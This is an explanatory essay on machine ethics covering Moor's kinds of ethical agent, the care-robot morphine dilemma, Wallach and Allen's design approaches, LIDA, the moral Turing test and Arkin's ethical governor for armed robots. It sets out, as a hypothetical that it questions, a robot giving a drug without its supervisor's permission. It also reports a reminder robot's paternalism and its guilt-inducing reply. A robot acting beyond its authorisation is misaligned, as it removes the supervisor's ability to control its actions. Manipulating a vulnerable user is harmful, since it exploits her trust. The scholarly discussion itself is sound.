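# Machine ethics: ethical requirements for robots and the measurement of moral trust

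## What is machine ethics, and what would make a robot's behaviour ethical?

Machine ethics is the study and design of machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. It draws on philosophy, artificial intelligence and robotics, and is also called machine morality, artificial morality or computational ethics. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) imagined a driverless train running out of control, with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other, and asked whether its computer should take this into account. They described the driverless trains then coming into use in cities such as Paris and Copenhagen as "ethically oblivious".

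Machine ethics is easily confused with robot ethics, which concerns how people should design, use and treat robots. The roboticist Alan Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, describes robot ethics as ethics for humans and machine ethics as ethics for robots. For example, whether an army should buy armed robots is a question of robot ethics, while what an armed robot should do when civilians stand near its target is a question of machine ethics. AI ethics is broader still. Slavkovik (2022), in *Automating Moral Reasoning*, treats machine ethics as one way of serving the aims of AI ethics, by enabling AI systems to make moral decisions.

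The case for separating machine ethics from the ethics of the people who design and use machines rests on autonomy. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) compares an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which a person steers around the room, with a Roomba, which steers itself. A person who steers a machine can be responsible for using it properly. When a machine works alone for long stretches, nobody is present when it makes a choice, so any moral care the situation requires must already be built into it. The two subjects still overlap. In *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality*, the psychologist Bertram Malle (2016) points out that it may be unethical to deploy a care robot that lacks knowledge of basic social norms, so whether its designers acted ethically can depend on what the robot is able to do.

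Here, an ethical requirement is a demand that a robot's behaviour respect a moral or legal norm, beyond doing its task well. Even a very simple robot can fail to meet one. Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video of a mobile robot that does little except set and give reminders. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, has her show the empty pillbox, and lectures her on the importance of taking it. A relative watches over the internet, with no hint that she knows. Later the robot reminds her that her favourite programme is starting, but she has guests and tells it to go away, and it replies, "You don't love me anymore." Although the reminders worked, the Andersons object to the paternalism, the apparent loss of privacy, and the suggestion to a vulnerable person that the machine is capable of love.

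### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Machines can be ethical in weaker and stronger senses, and most writers in the field sort them by a scheme from the philosopher James Moor. He set it out in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) and returned to it with further examples in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). (Moor himself says "robot ethics" for what others call machine ethics.)

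An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot jockey that rides racing camels in Qatar. It contains no moral rules, but it reduced the demand for enslaved boys as jockeys.

An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose designers have built moral considerations into it, usually as safety or security features. Examples include an aircraft's autopilot and a cash machine that checks the account and caps the daily withdrawal. Such a machine responds in fixed ways to situations its designers foresaw.

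Explicit ethical agents identify morally relevant information in a variety of situations, apply general principles to it, and can work out a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. In 2009 Moor had to take his examples from fiction, chiefly Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. Winfield has since built a laboratory robot that leaves its path to block another robot heading for danger, and he considers it an explicit ethical agent.

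A full ethical agent makes moral judgments and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are Moor's prime example, and no robot qualifies.

Moor advised aiming for explicit ethical agents, since full agency may never be achievable and he thought stopping at implicit agents would be settling for too little. Moor's *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. Anderson and Anderson report the view that a neural network trained to behave well falls somewhere in between, since it may follow no identifiable principle. Susan Leigh Anderson thinks the distinction matters mainly because a machine that has calculated its action from a principle can justify the action to the people it affects by citing that principle.

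None of this requires settling whether a machine could be a moral agent in the way a person is. Allen and colleagues set that question aside and described the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents. Moor defended the same approach by analogy with a chess program, which has no consciousness but plays good chess because it receives the right information and processes it well. He wanted to judge a robot's moral competence empirically, area by area, either by comparing its decisions with people's or by asking it for its reasons. He preferred asking for reasons because people disagree so much about the decisions. That test seems weaker than he supposed, since a machine could give an excellent reason that played no part in its choice.

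### A patient in pain and a doctor out of reach

One case recurs throughout the literature on care robots. In the short version Malle gave in a 2014 interview with Brown University, a cancer patient begs a medical robot for more morphine, but the supervising doctor cannot be reached to approve the request. What should the robot do?

Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, and Malle give the longer version in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014). In it, a robot looks after a largely immobile person at home. It prepares food, checks that the patient takes the required medicine, and must always keep the patient's pain as low as possible. It must also consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. After a very bad night, the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot offers to help find a more comfortable position, and the patient asks for pain medication instead.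 The robot calls the supervisor repeatedly, but the wireless connection is down.

Scheutz and Malle write the problem in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. G stands for "the robot gives the drug", P for "the robot has permission" and H for "the patient is in pain". O means "it is obligatory that", ◇ means "it is physically possible that", and ¬ means "not".

1. ¬P → O¬G (without permission, the robot ought not to give the drug)
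2. H → OG (if the patient is in pain, it ought to give the drug)
3. ¬P (it has no permission)
4. H (the patient is in pain)
5. O¬G (from 1 and 3)
6. OG (from 2 and 4)
7. ¬◇(G ∧ ¬G) (it cannot both give the drug and not give it)

Lines 5 and 6 can both be true, just as a person who has made two incompatible promises can be obliged to keep both. They lead to a contradiction when combined with Immanuel Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". If the robot ought to do both things, it must be able to do both, and it is not. One obligation then has to be dropped, but the logic does not determine which.

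Scheutz and Malle suggest how the robot could justify giving the drug without permission. Because the supervisor is out of reach, the robot cannot obtain permission, so by Kant's principle it has no obligation to obtain it. It may then also drop the rule against acting without permission, give the drug, and keep a record of this reasoning to show the supervisor. Dropping the rule is doubtful, because the robot is able to withhold the drug, and Kant's principle therefore leaves the prohibition in place. A rule that requires permission would also be of little use if it lapsed whenever the supervisor could not be reached. The conclusion is attractive because the example stipulates that the drug is harmless here and that the robot knows it. Nobody can stipulate that in the morphine version, because too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing.

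Suppose the robot is as safe and accurate as engineering can make it. It never bumps into the bed, reads the patient's grimace correctly, selects the right drug and measures the right dose. These abilities help it carry out either option well, but they do not help it choose between them. An instruction to prevent harm does not help much either, because the patient suffers if the robot waits and may come to harm if it acts. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle calls safety features such as an iron's automatic shut-off the simplest form of machine morality. He thinks robots need such features, but that they are not enough for any robot that has to go beyond preprogrammed responses.

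A designer could settle the matter beforehand by forbidding the robot to give the drug without permission, and for morphine that may well be the right rule. But the designer would then have made the moral decision for every patient, and the robot would treat mild discomfort and agony alike. Scheutz and Malle observe that a human carer would probably consider how severe the pain is and whether she could later justify breaking the order. They also argue that such conflicts arise easily, because when both acting and not acting would harm someone, an order to do either is enough to put the robot in a dilemma. They give no figures for how often this would happen in an ordinary home. For a robot with a narrow job, a few well-chosen fixed rules might be enough.

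### Four ideas about what makes an action right

To give a robot more than a fixed rule, its designers need some view of what makes one choice better than another. Most proposals in machine ethics rely on one or more of four ideas.

One view, called deontology, is that some acts are duties and others are forbidden, even when breaking the rule would do good. Kant is its best-known proponent. On a strict reading, a robot with a duty to obey the medication order must withhold the drug. The British philosopher W. D. Ross held a softer view, in which people have several "prima facie" duties, each binding unless a weightier one overrides it. Relieving pain and respecting the doctor's authority could both be duties of this kind. Anderson and Anderson note that this view is difficult to program because Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty takes priority.

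Consequentialism judges an act by its results. Its classic form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, which counts everyone's well-being equally, and it lends itself to arithmetic. For each action open to the robot, one estimates how intense each affected person's pleasure or pain would be, how long it would last and how probable it is, multiplies the three, and adds up the results:

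total for an action = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over everyone affected

The robot then takes the action with the highest total. In the morphine case, the patient's relief counts in favour of giving the drug and the risk of an overdose counts against it, so the choice depends on estimates the robot may not be able to make. Winfield, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, still considers reasoning about consequences easier to build into a robot than duties or virtues, because a robot can simulate the results of its actions. But a flat prohibition is also simple enough to program, and the hard part of programming duties is handling the exceptions.

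Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character. On this view, the right action is what a kind, honest and sensible carer would do, and the carer works that out through trained judgment more than from a formula. This fits how people talk about good nurses, but it gives a programmer much less to work with than a formula would.

The fourth idea comes from psychology and the social sciences. A norm is a shared rule about what one should or should not do in a given context, and Malle describes morality as a system of norms that a community adopts to bring its members' behaviour into line with its interests. People use norms to decide what to do, what to expect of others and whose job something is. Norms also vary with the setting, so punching someone is acceptable in a boxing ring but almost nowhere else. For the care robot, the question is what patients, nurses and doctors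 in that place expect of whoever is at the bedside, including when they would excuse a breach of the rule. Malle says a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a child does. This is workable where the community agrees, but it offers little help where the community is divided or its norms are bad.

These ideas concern what a robot should do, but they don't specify how designers should achieve it. Designers can work top-down, by stating rules or a theory and deriving behaviour from them, or bottom-up, by having the machine learn from cases and feedback.

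### Origins of the field

Asimov's three laws of robotics were the first popular version of machine ethics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Moor points out that a robot taking this law literally might have to roam the world preventing accidents, or frustrate its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

Roboticists held a first workshop on robot ethics in 2002, and in 2005 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence hosted a symposium on machine ethics, which the Andersons helped to organise. Its programme (AAAI, 2005) includes papers on Asimov's laws, on top-down and bottom-up design, and on a "Utilibot", a mobile robot based on utilitarianism. The 2006 articles by Moor and by Allen and colleagues appeared together in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*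 (2008) is about how to design artificial moral agents, their term for machines that factor moral considerations into their choices. Ronald Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) is about armed robots and the laws of war.

Malle counted 41 academic publications on robots and ethics up to 2004, 88 from 2005 to 2009, and 179 from 2010 to 2014. His search terms covered both robot ethics and machine ethics, so the counts reflect interest in the whole area and don't show how much of it concerned building moral machines.

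Tucker (2014) reported in Defense One that the US Office of Naval Research would spend $7.5 million over five years on efforts to build ethical robots, funding researchers at Tufts, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Brown, Yale and Georgetown. The project's page, Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, describes one award to a joint team, whose task was to find out what human moral competence consists of, model it, and demonstrate robots that could reason and act on it. Scheutz led the team, and Malle was a co-investigator. Malle told Brown University that spring that "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical." In 2025, Winfield wrote that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use.

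As part of the project, Malle planned to ask people whether they would put their loved ones in such a robot's care. A good record of measuring doses correctly would not be enough to answer that, because a family also needs some way to tell whether it can trust the robot to do right by the patient when nobody is checking.

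## How did Wallach and Allen propose to teach machines right from wrong?

Wendell Wallach, a scholar at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind then at Indiana University, began by asking how engineers could make the machines they were already building behave more morally. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen called the software of the day "ethically blind" because its choices involved no explicit moral reasoning. They concluded that a machine would need both stated principles and trained habits, because relying on either alone causes problems.

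The work grew out of an article that an AI journal had invited Allen to write. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 interview, Allen recalls that he asked an ethicist colleague, Gary Varner, to join him, and that they first wondered whether a computer could work out what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires. In their later book, Wallach and Allen tried not to prejudge which theory is correct. Allen thought this workable because people who disagree about theory agree on a good deal in practice. For example, utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists all think it wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on a train. He complained that most machines making harmful decisions had no way to take the harm into account.

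### Autonomy and sensitivity

Wallach and Allen place technologies on two axes: autonomy, which is how much a machine can do without direct human control, and ethical sensitivity, which is how well it can detect and respond to the morally relevant features of a situation. According to Yale Scientific's *Machine Morality*, an article about Wallach's work, a hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a little of both because it senses the temperature and can turn on a furnace. Temperature is hardly a moral consideration, so the thermostat is sensitive only in the most general sense.

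A machine can be high on one axis and low on the other. Allen and colleagues describe how Allen drove from Texas to California and tried to buy fuel with a credit card he had not used on the way. The card company's computer flagged his account for a suspicious purchase, and the flag stayed until he explained the situation to a human agent by phone. The computer acted on its own, but it did not take into account that it might strand a traveller. A program that advises doctors on informed consent is the reverse, since it constantly deals with moral considerations but leaves every action to the doctor.

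As a machine moves up both axes, it passes from operational morality through functional morality towards full moral agency. In operational morality, the designers make the moral decisions in advance. This works where the surroundings are predictable and the machine has few options. Yale Scientific gives the example of a care robot whose patient refuses medication. The designers can foresee the refusal and program a response, such as waiting an hour and then telling a nurse. Moor's implicit ethical agents, such as the cash machine, are at roughly this level.

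Functional morality means that the machine can itself assess whether its possible actions are morally acceptable. It becomes necessary once designers can no longer predict the situations the machine will face. Suppose the patient refuses the pills because they made her sick yesterday, and her visiting son is urging her to swallow them. A functionally moral robot would have to notice these facts and judge whether to insist, wait or call someone. Adult humans have full moral agency.

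Allen did not intend these distinctions to be strict, and he left open whether machines could ever reach the highest level. In 2010 he thought that machines were gaining autonomy while very few researchers were working on their sensitivity. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) still described machines that could follow moral principles as a remote prospect.

### Starting from rules

A designer who works top-down picks a moral theory or a set of rules, determines what a computer would need to apply it, and builds the system accordingly. Asimov's three laws are the best-known proposal of this kind. The first forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. The second requires it to obey humans unless this conflicts with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. The ranking is meant to settle conflicts between the laws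 in advance.

Ranking Asimov's laws can settle a conflict between two of them, but not a conflict within one. If two people give a robot opposite orders, the second law doesn't determine which to obey. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach describes a worse case: a robot nurse is holding a crying baby in a cellar where people are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all. Silencing the baby by force may injure it, and doing nothing may let everyone die, so the first law forbids both. In 1985 Asimov added a law that put humanity as a whole above the other three, but *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* concludes that this in no way removed the dilemmas. Asimov wrote his stories to find such trouble, so they show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often a working robot would meet it.

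The pain-medication case has the same problem. The first law does not settle it, since the patient may come to harm either way, and neither does the second, because the doctor's standing instruction and the patient's plea are both orders from humans.

Utilitarian calculation seems to avoid such deadlocks because it always produces a ranking, but the robot has to know where to stop counting consequences. If each action can turn out in ten ways, and each of those can lead to ten more, there are a million possible sequences after six steps. In the morphine case, the robot would have to consider relief, the risk of an overdose, whether the doctor will still rely on the robot tomorrow, and whether the hospital will stop using such robots. Allen calls this a "computational black hole" because nobody could gather and process all the information the rule requires.

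A designer can make the sum manageable by limiting what the robot considers. *Utilibot*, the utilitarian robot proposed at the 2005 symposium, was to deal only with human health and safety. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* discusses another remedy, the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which the agent accepts any option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Both remedies are sensible, and people do something similar all the time. But the designer still has to choose the limits, and that choice can change the robot's decision. A robot that looks only at the next few hours may favour giving the morphine, while one that looks at the next year may favour waiting.

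Kant's categorical imperative requires people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow, which involves no such sum. To apply it, a machine would have to state the principle behind its proposed action, model a world in which everyone acts on that principle, and check whether the action would still make sense there. The first step is difficult because one action fits many principles. "Give a restricted drug whenever a patient asks" fails the test, since requiring permission would mean nothing if every carer did this. "Relieve severe pain with a safe dose when no doctor can be reached" might pass. Both describe what the robot is about to do. Even if the designer chooses the second, someone has to tell the robot what counts as severe pain and a safe dose.

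More specific rules are easier to program, but Allen doubts that anyone can write rules specific enough to apply clearly in all circumstances. One of his examples is "never violate a direct order from a human being", which a good agent would sometimes have to break. Allen and colleagues suggest designers could treat some rules as hard constraints, which the machine may never violate, and others as soft constraints, which may give way to other goals, as Ross's prima facie duties may. If the rule about approval is soft, the designer needs a formula for how much pain outweighs it.

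The robot must also identify when a rule applies. Wallach asks how a system would recognise a morally significant situation, or determine whether it has enough information to decide. A robot that classifies the patient's begging as an ordinary request would never weigh her pain.

Explicit rules let a machine justify its actions, and they suit narrow tasks with settled norms. Ronald Arkin relied on the second advantage when he based his ethical governor for armed robots on the laws of war.

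### Starting from experience

A designer who works bottom-up may use a moral theory to say what the system should achieve, but does not build the theory into how it makes decisions. Alan Turing suggested an approach like this in 1950, when he proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind rather than an adult's and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Wallach hoped that theories of how children develop morally, such as those of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, would eventually guide such an education.

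Another approach is modeled on evolution. A programmer creates a population of simple software agents, lets them interact, and makes more copies of those that do best, with small random changes. Peter Danielson and others used simulations of this kind to study how social values emerge. Cooperation can spread without anyone programming it, because agents that cooperate with one another may do better than agents that cheat. But the programmer still has to define "doing best", and rewarding agents for being just is much harder than rewarding them for collecting points.

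Other researchers have trained systems directly on moral problems. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, trained a small neural network to classify actions as acceptable or unacceptable from descriptions such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved." *From Asimov’s laws to real world challenges* reports mixed results and suggests that the network would also need moral principles to be accurate and to give reasons for its verdicts. A later proposal, *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, describes an agent in a simple simulated world that learns to balance profit against fair dealing.

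Wallach and Allen first objected that the bottom-up approach is slow. They thought both evolution and learning were still a long way from producing anything like moral judgment, even though a computer can run through thousands of generations quickly. Wallach wrote in 2009 that existing learning algorithms fell far short of what very young children can do. This objection is much weaker now, since large language models learn a great deal about human norms from text.

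A more lasting problem is that a machine that learns from ordinary people's behaviour can pick up their prejudices. Nobody may notice, because it is often unclear why a complex learning system produced a particular result. Allen and colleagues point out that even the usual way of raising moral human beings is unreliable, which raises doubts about how well it would work for machines. Designers can copy a well-trained system instead of training each machine separately, but they would copy its faults too.

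Training also does not guarantee that the machine will keep to any particular principle. Suppose a care robot has learned from thousands of records of how nurses dealt with requests for pain relief. It might respond to signs that no rule mentions, such as a change in the patient's voice. But if the nurses tended to disbelieve some kinds of patient, the robot will probably treat those patients' requests the same way. The doctor was almost always within reach in those records, so few of them resemble the present case. The robot may give the morphine because patients in this much pain usually received it, without having learned that someone had to approve it first.

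### Combining the two

In Allen's hybrid design, a trained, reactive layer handles the immediate response, since there is rarely time to work out all the consequences of an action. The machine then evaluates the outcome against stated principles, sometimes long afterwards, because it may only become apparent later that the action hurt someone or violated a right. If it did, the machine should retrain its reactions or revise its principles. Duties, consequences and dispositions all count in the decision, and none of them always takes priority.

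He calls this approach virtue-based because it resembles Aristotle's ethics. For Aristotle, a person becomes honest or kind by practising until the right response comes readily, but also needs the judgment to recognise unusual situations. In a machine, a trained layer could supply something like the habit, while the principles could supply something like the judgment. Allen admitted that building a machine able to reform its own principles was a very hard problem, and perhaps the point at which the project becomes science fiction.

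Wallach adds what he calls supra-rational faculties, which are capacities beyond reasoning, such as emotions, social skills and having a body among other people. If a robot makes someone angry or sad, that reaction is information about what the robot did. Allen thinks the robot should then re-evaluate the action, though not necessarily change it, since a patient may be angry about a good decision. *From Asimov’s laws to real world challenges* notes that a financial system could calculate overall welfare without these faculties, while a robot in a home or hospital needs to read people's feelings. It is less clear whether the robot also needs feelings of its own. A machine without fear or anger would avoid some common causes of human wrongdoing, and Allen worries that if a robot merely looks sad, people will believe it has empathy that it lacks.

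In the pain-medication case, a hybrid robot's trained layer would recognise severe distress and look for ways to relieve it, but its principles would require approval for morphine. The robot might therefore reposition the patient, keep calling, and try another doctor or an ambulance. When the connection returned, it would review what had happened and perhaps propose a standing arrangement for similar nights. This is better than either method alone, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do if every alternative fails. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* instead proposes using learning only to estimate the relevant quantities, such as the risk of an overdose, and explicit rules to make the decision. That makes the decision easier to inspect, although a bad estimate could still produce a bad decision.

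### The design based on LIDA

*A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) used LIDA to explain how the parts could work together. LIDA is a general model of the mind that the computer scientist Stan Franklin and his group had been developing. It extended an earlier program, IDA, which found new postings for US Navy sailors. LIDA follows global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness, in which many specialised processes run at once and compete for attention, and the winner sends its content to all the others.

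LIDA runs in short cycles. In each one, the agent takes in information, recognises objects and situations, retrieves related memories, and assembles a model of what is happening. Small programs called codelets each promote some part of that model, and the system broadcasts the strongest combination. The broadcast activates possible actions, from which the agent selects one. LIDA represents feelings as items in memory with a positive or negative value. These feelings strengthen the ideas and actions connected with them, and so serve as the agent's motives.

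Most choices take a single cycle, but an unfamiliar situation leads to deliberation that lasts many cycles. Wallach and colleagues give the example of an employee who is tempted to copy the company's expensive Photoshop software onto a home computer.

1. One codelet, a proposer, brings up the idea of copying the program, and a timer starts.
2. Copying is linked in memory to stealing, which retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal". An objector brings this up, and the timer stops and resets.
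3. A supporter brings up the point that most of the use would be for the company, and the timer restarts.
4. If the timer runs out before another objection appears, the agent will normally act on the proposal.

Each restart gives a little less time, and each idea loses strength whenever it wins attention, so the argument should not go on for ever. If the agent often applies a rule in similar situations, the rule can become automatic and stop the proposal from arising. After the agent acts, another codelet compares the result with what the agent expected, and the difference makes the behaviour more or less likely next time. LIDA is therefore a hybrid in which rules, feelings and learning all affect the same competition.

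The patient's distress would strengthen the proposal to give her morphine, and the rule about approval would supply an objection. A supporter might add that the doctor cannot be reached. Wallach and colleagues expect a strong rule to outlast weak proposals and force the agent to come up with more creative ones, such as finding another doctor. But the model also speeds up a decision as a deadline approaches, so the agent may act before it has dealt with every objection. The mechanism doesn't make any rule absolute, so a designer who wanted to forbid unapproved morphine would have to add a separate block.

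This was still a design on paper, as only parts of LIDA were running and the codelets that would pick out morally relevant information did not yet exist. LIDA also had no theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people believe and want, which a carer needs constantly. Wallach and colleagues call the model "morally neutral" and accept that such an agent could act on strong impulses without considering anyone else. The design shows how one system could use both rules and feelings to make a single decision, but it gives no evidence that the decisions would be good. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness And Ethics*, also used LIDA to propose that consciousness has a functional role in most, if not all, moral decisions.

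### The moral Turing test

Because people disagree about what is moral, it isn't obvious how to check whether an attempt to build a moral machine has succeeded. Allen, Varner and Jason Zinser considered this problem in their 2000 article, *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*. They adapted Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the moral Turing test, the conversation is restricted to morality, and the machine passes if judges cannot identify it more often than they would by chance.

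A machine could pass a test of conversation by talking well about morality, however it behaved. The article therefore also considered giving the judge pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. But a machine could fail this test by behaving better than humans. If a robot always told patients the truth and human carers sometimes lied to them, the judge might identify the robot by its honesty.

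The comparative version removes this problem by having the judge decide which of the two behaved less morally. A machine can then be recognisably different and still pass, as long as it is not judged the less moral. But the standard is still human conduct, and the three doubted that this was high enough, because people often behave badly and we may not want to accept the same from machines. Moral perfection may be impossible to compute, so the right standard presumably lies somewhere between human conduct and perfection, but the test does not define it. A comparison over many cases could also hide a rare disaster, such as a care robot that behaves better than the nurses on ninety-nine nights and gives a fatal dose on the hundredth.

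Philosophers still disagree about the moral Turing test. Bohn defends it in *The Moral Turing Test*. Antipov (2025), in *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI*, lists imitation and lack of understanding among its problems but sees practical value in criteria for checking a system's ethics. Such a check might satisfy a hospital, which mainly needs to know how the robot will behave, but the hospital would still have to ask whether the test included a night when the doctor could not be reached.

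## How does Arkin's ethical governor hold back a forbidden action?

The ethical governor is software that checks an armed robot's proposed use of force before the robot carries it out. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed it to enforce the laws of war. If a proposed attack would break one of the encoded rules, the governor blocks it. Arkin's group built a prototype and tested it in simulation but not on a real robot.

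The US Army Research Office paid for the project. According to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, Arkin proposed it in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, much less than his earlier defence grants. He called it "a hard sell" and handed in the results without learning whether the Defense Department would use them.

### The hypothesis about soldiers and robots

Arkin hypothesizes that autonomous robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He does not expect them to be perfect, but argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot would save civilian lives if it broke the rules less often than the soldier it replaced.

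Arkin gives several reasons for thinking this possible. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at. Fear and anger do not affect its judgment. It could carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites this as a probable factor when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their violations, and its presence might deter some of them.

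Arkin bases the human side of the comparison mainly on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or destroying their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Asked whether they would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, 60% of the marines and 45% of the soldiers did not say yes. Angry troops were about twice as likely as others to mistreat civilians.

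These figures show that soldiers often fall short, but they include no data on robots. Arkin also told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that armies should use such robots only in high-intensity fighting between states and not in counter-insurgency. The troops in the survey were fighting an insurgency, so their conduct is a poor guide to how soldiers would behave in the wars where he would use the robots.

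Doing better than soldiers may not satisfy the public either. Arkin's project also ran an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, military personnel and members of the public, and he summarised the results for the Army in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009). Of the respondents, 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, in open warfare or in covert operations. The typical respondent was a young Western man with a positive attitude to robots, so the sample was not representative, but it was not hostile to the technology.

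### A checkpoint between deciding and firing

Arkin named the governor after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. It is a separate component that engineers can add to an existing robot, between the controller, which chooses what to do, and the actuators, which move the robot and release its weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, write ρ for the response that the controller proposes and ∅ for the null response, in which the robot does not fire. The governor's job is then:

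- if ρ is permissible, pass ρ to the actuators
- if ρ is an unethical use of lethal force, replace it with ∅ or with an acceptable alternative

Whenever the governor intervenes, it also reports which rule triggered the intervention to the robot's planning system and the human operator, so that they can choose another action.

Each rule is a "constraint", a record with seven fields. The prototype's rule about cultural sites looks roughly like this:

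| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Short description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The law against attacking cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | The class of rule, which determines when the governor applies it |
| Logical form | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

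The governor uses the logical form to make its decision. The descriptions are there so that it can explain the decision to people.

A constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a commander's instructions on when troops may use force in a particular operation. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The robot stores the laws of war in long-term memory, since they rarely change, and loads each mission's rules of engagement into short-term memory.

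One part of the governor combines data from the sensors, the mission map and outside intelligence into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", that the governor can compare with its constraints. It produces a new set of statements each time the controller proposes an action. For a target's identity, the robot's perception software also supplies a degree of certainty, which must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.

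A human must first have authorised the use of lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need. The governor then applies four tests in order:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? If not, it holds its fire and may move to get a better view.
2. Does any active prohibition apply? A single one is enough to block the attack. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot treats it as a non-combatant and calls friendly forces to take a prisoner.
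3. Does at least one active obligation apply? If not, the robot holds its fire and continues its mission.
4. Can the robot attack with proportionate force? If not, it holds its fire.

In logical notation, with D for "the target is identified", F₁, F₂ and so on for the prohibitions, O₁, O₂ and so on for the obligations, and R for "a proportionate attack is available", the robot may fire only if:

D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …) ∧ R

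The third test makes the governor stricter than a list of forbidden acts would be. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) hold that an attack must be permissible and that someone must also have ordered attacks of that kind. Requiring an order makes it easier to establish who is responsible for the result.

The order of the tests also settles conflicts between rules. Suppose the home-care robot described by Scheutz and Malle had this kind of governor, with "give no drug without permission" as a prohibition and "relieve severe pain" as an obligation. The robot would withhold the drug because it would never reach the obligation. This avoids the deadlock, but only because prohibitions always take priority. That default is often sensible in war, where holding fire usually spares civilians, but less so when caring for a patient. Arkin and his colleagues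 seem to have seen some of this difficulty. They used simple predicate logic for the governor because the laws of war are fairly explicit, and thought deontic logic would suit health care better.

### Choosing how much force to use

Proportionality requires that the harm an attack does to civilians is not excessive for its military purpose. Arkin adopted a stricter version, the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. It requires attackers to try to reduce harm to civilians as well as avoid aiming at them.

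The prototype searches for an acceptable combination of weapon and release position. It starts with the weapon most effective against the target and goes through the positions from which the robot could release it. It rejects any position that would break a prohibition, for instance because the blast would reach a hospital. For each remaining position, it estimates the deaths and the damage to buildings, and it keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the importance of the target, the prototype tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, the robot does not fire.

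The limit on collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property, depends on a table with five levels of military necessity. The robot may cause no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. Arkin's group invented both these limits and the weapon data for the demonstration. For example, they gave a guided bomb a 90% chance of success against a small convoy and a 2,000-foot radius within which it might kill civilians. They gave a Hellfire missile a 20% chance and a 20-foot radius.

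Regardless of the invented numbers, the search has a weakness because it stops at the first weapon whose damage is within the limit. It finds the least harmful way to use that weapon but does not check whether another weapon would spare more people. Walzer's principle seems to require that comparison, even if a commander might reasonably decide that the safer weapon was too likely to miss.

### Two simulated missions

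In the simulations, a drone armed with missiles and guided bombs followed a fixed route, searching for enemy forces. It was allowed to attack only inside two "kill zones" set by the mission's rules, and the targets had a fairly low military necessity of 2. The group set the controller to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In one mission, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. It had identified them, and they were inside a kill zone. The controller issued a command to attack. But the governor had also received the statement that the target was near a cultural landmark, because Arkin's group had classified the cemetery as one. The prohibition therefore applied, so the governor suppressed the attack and reported the reason.

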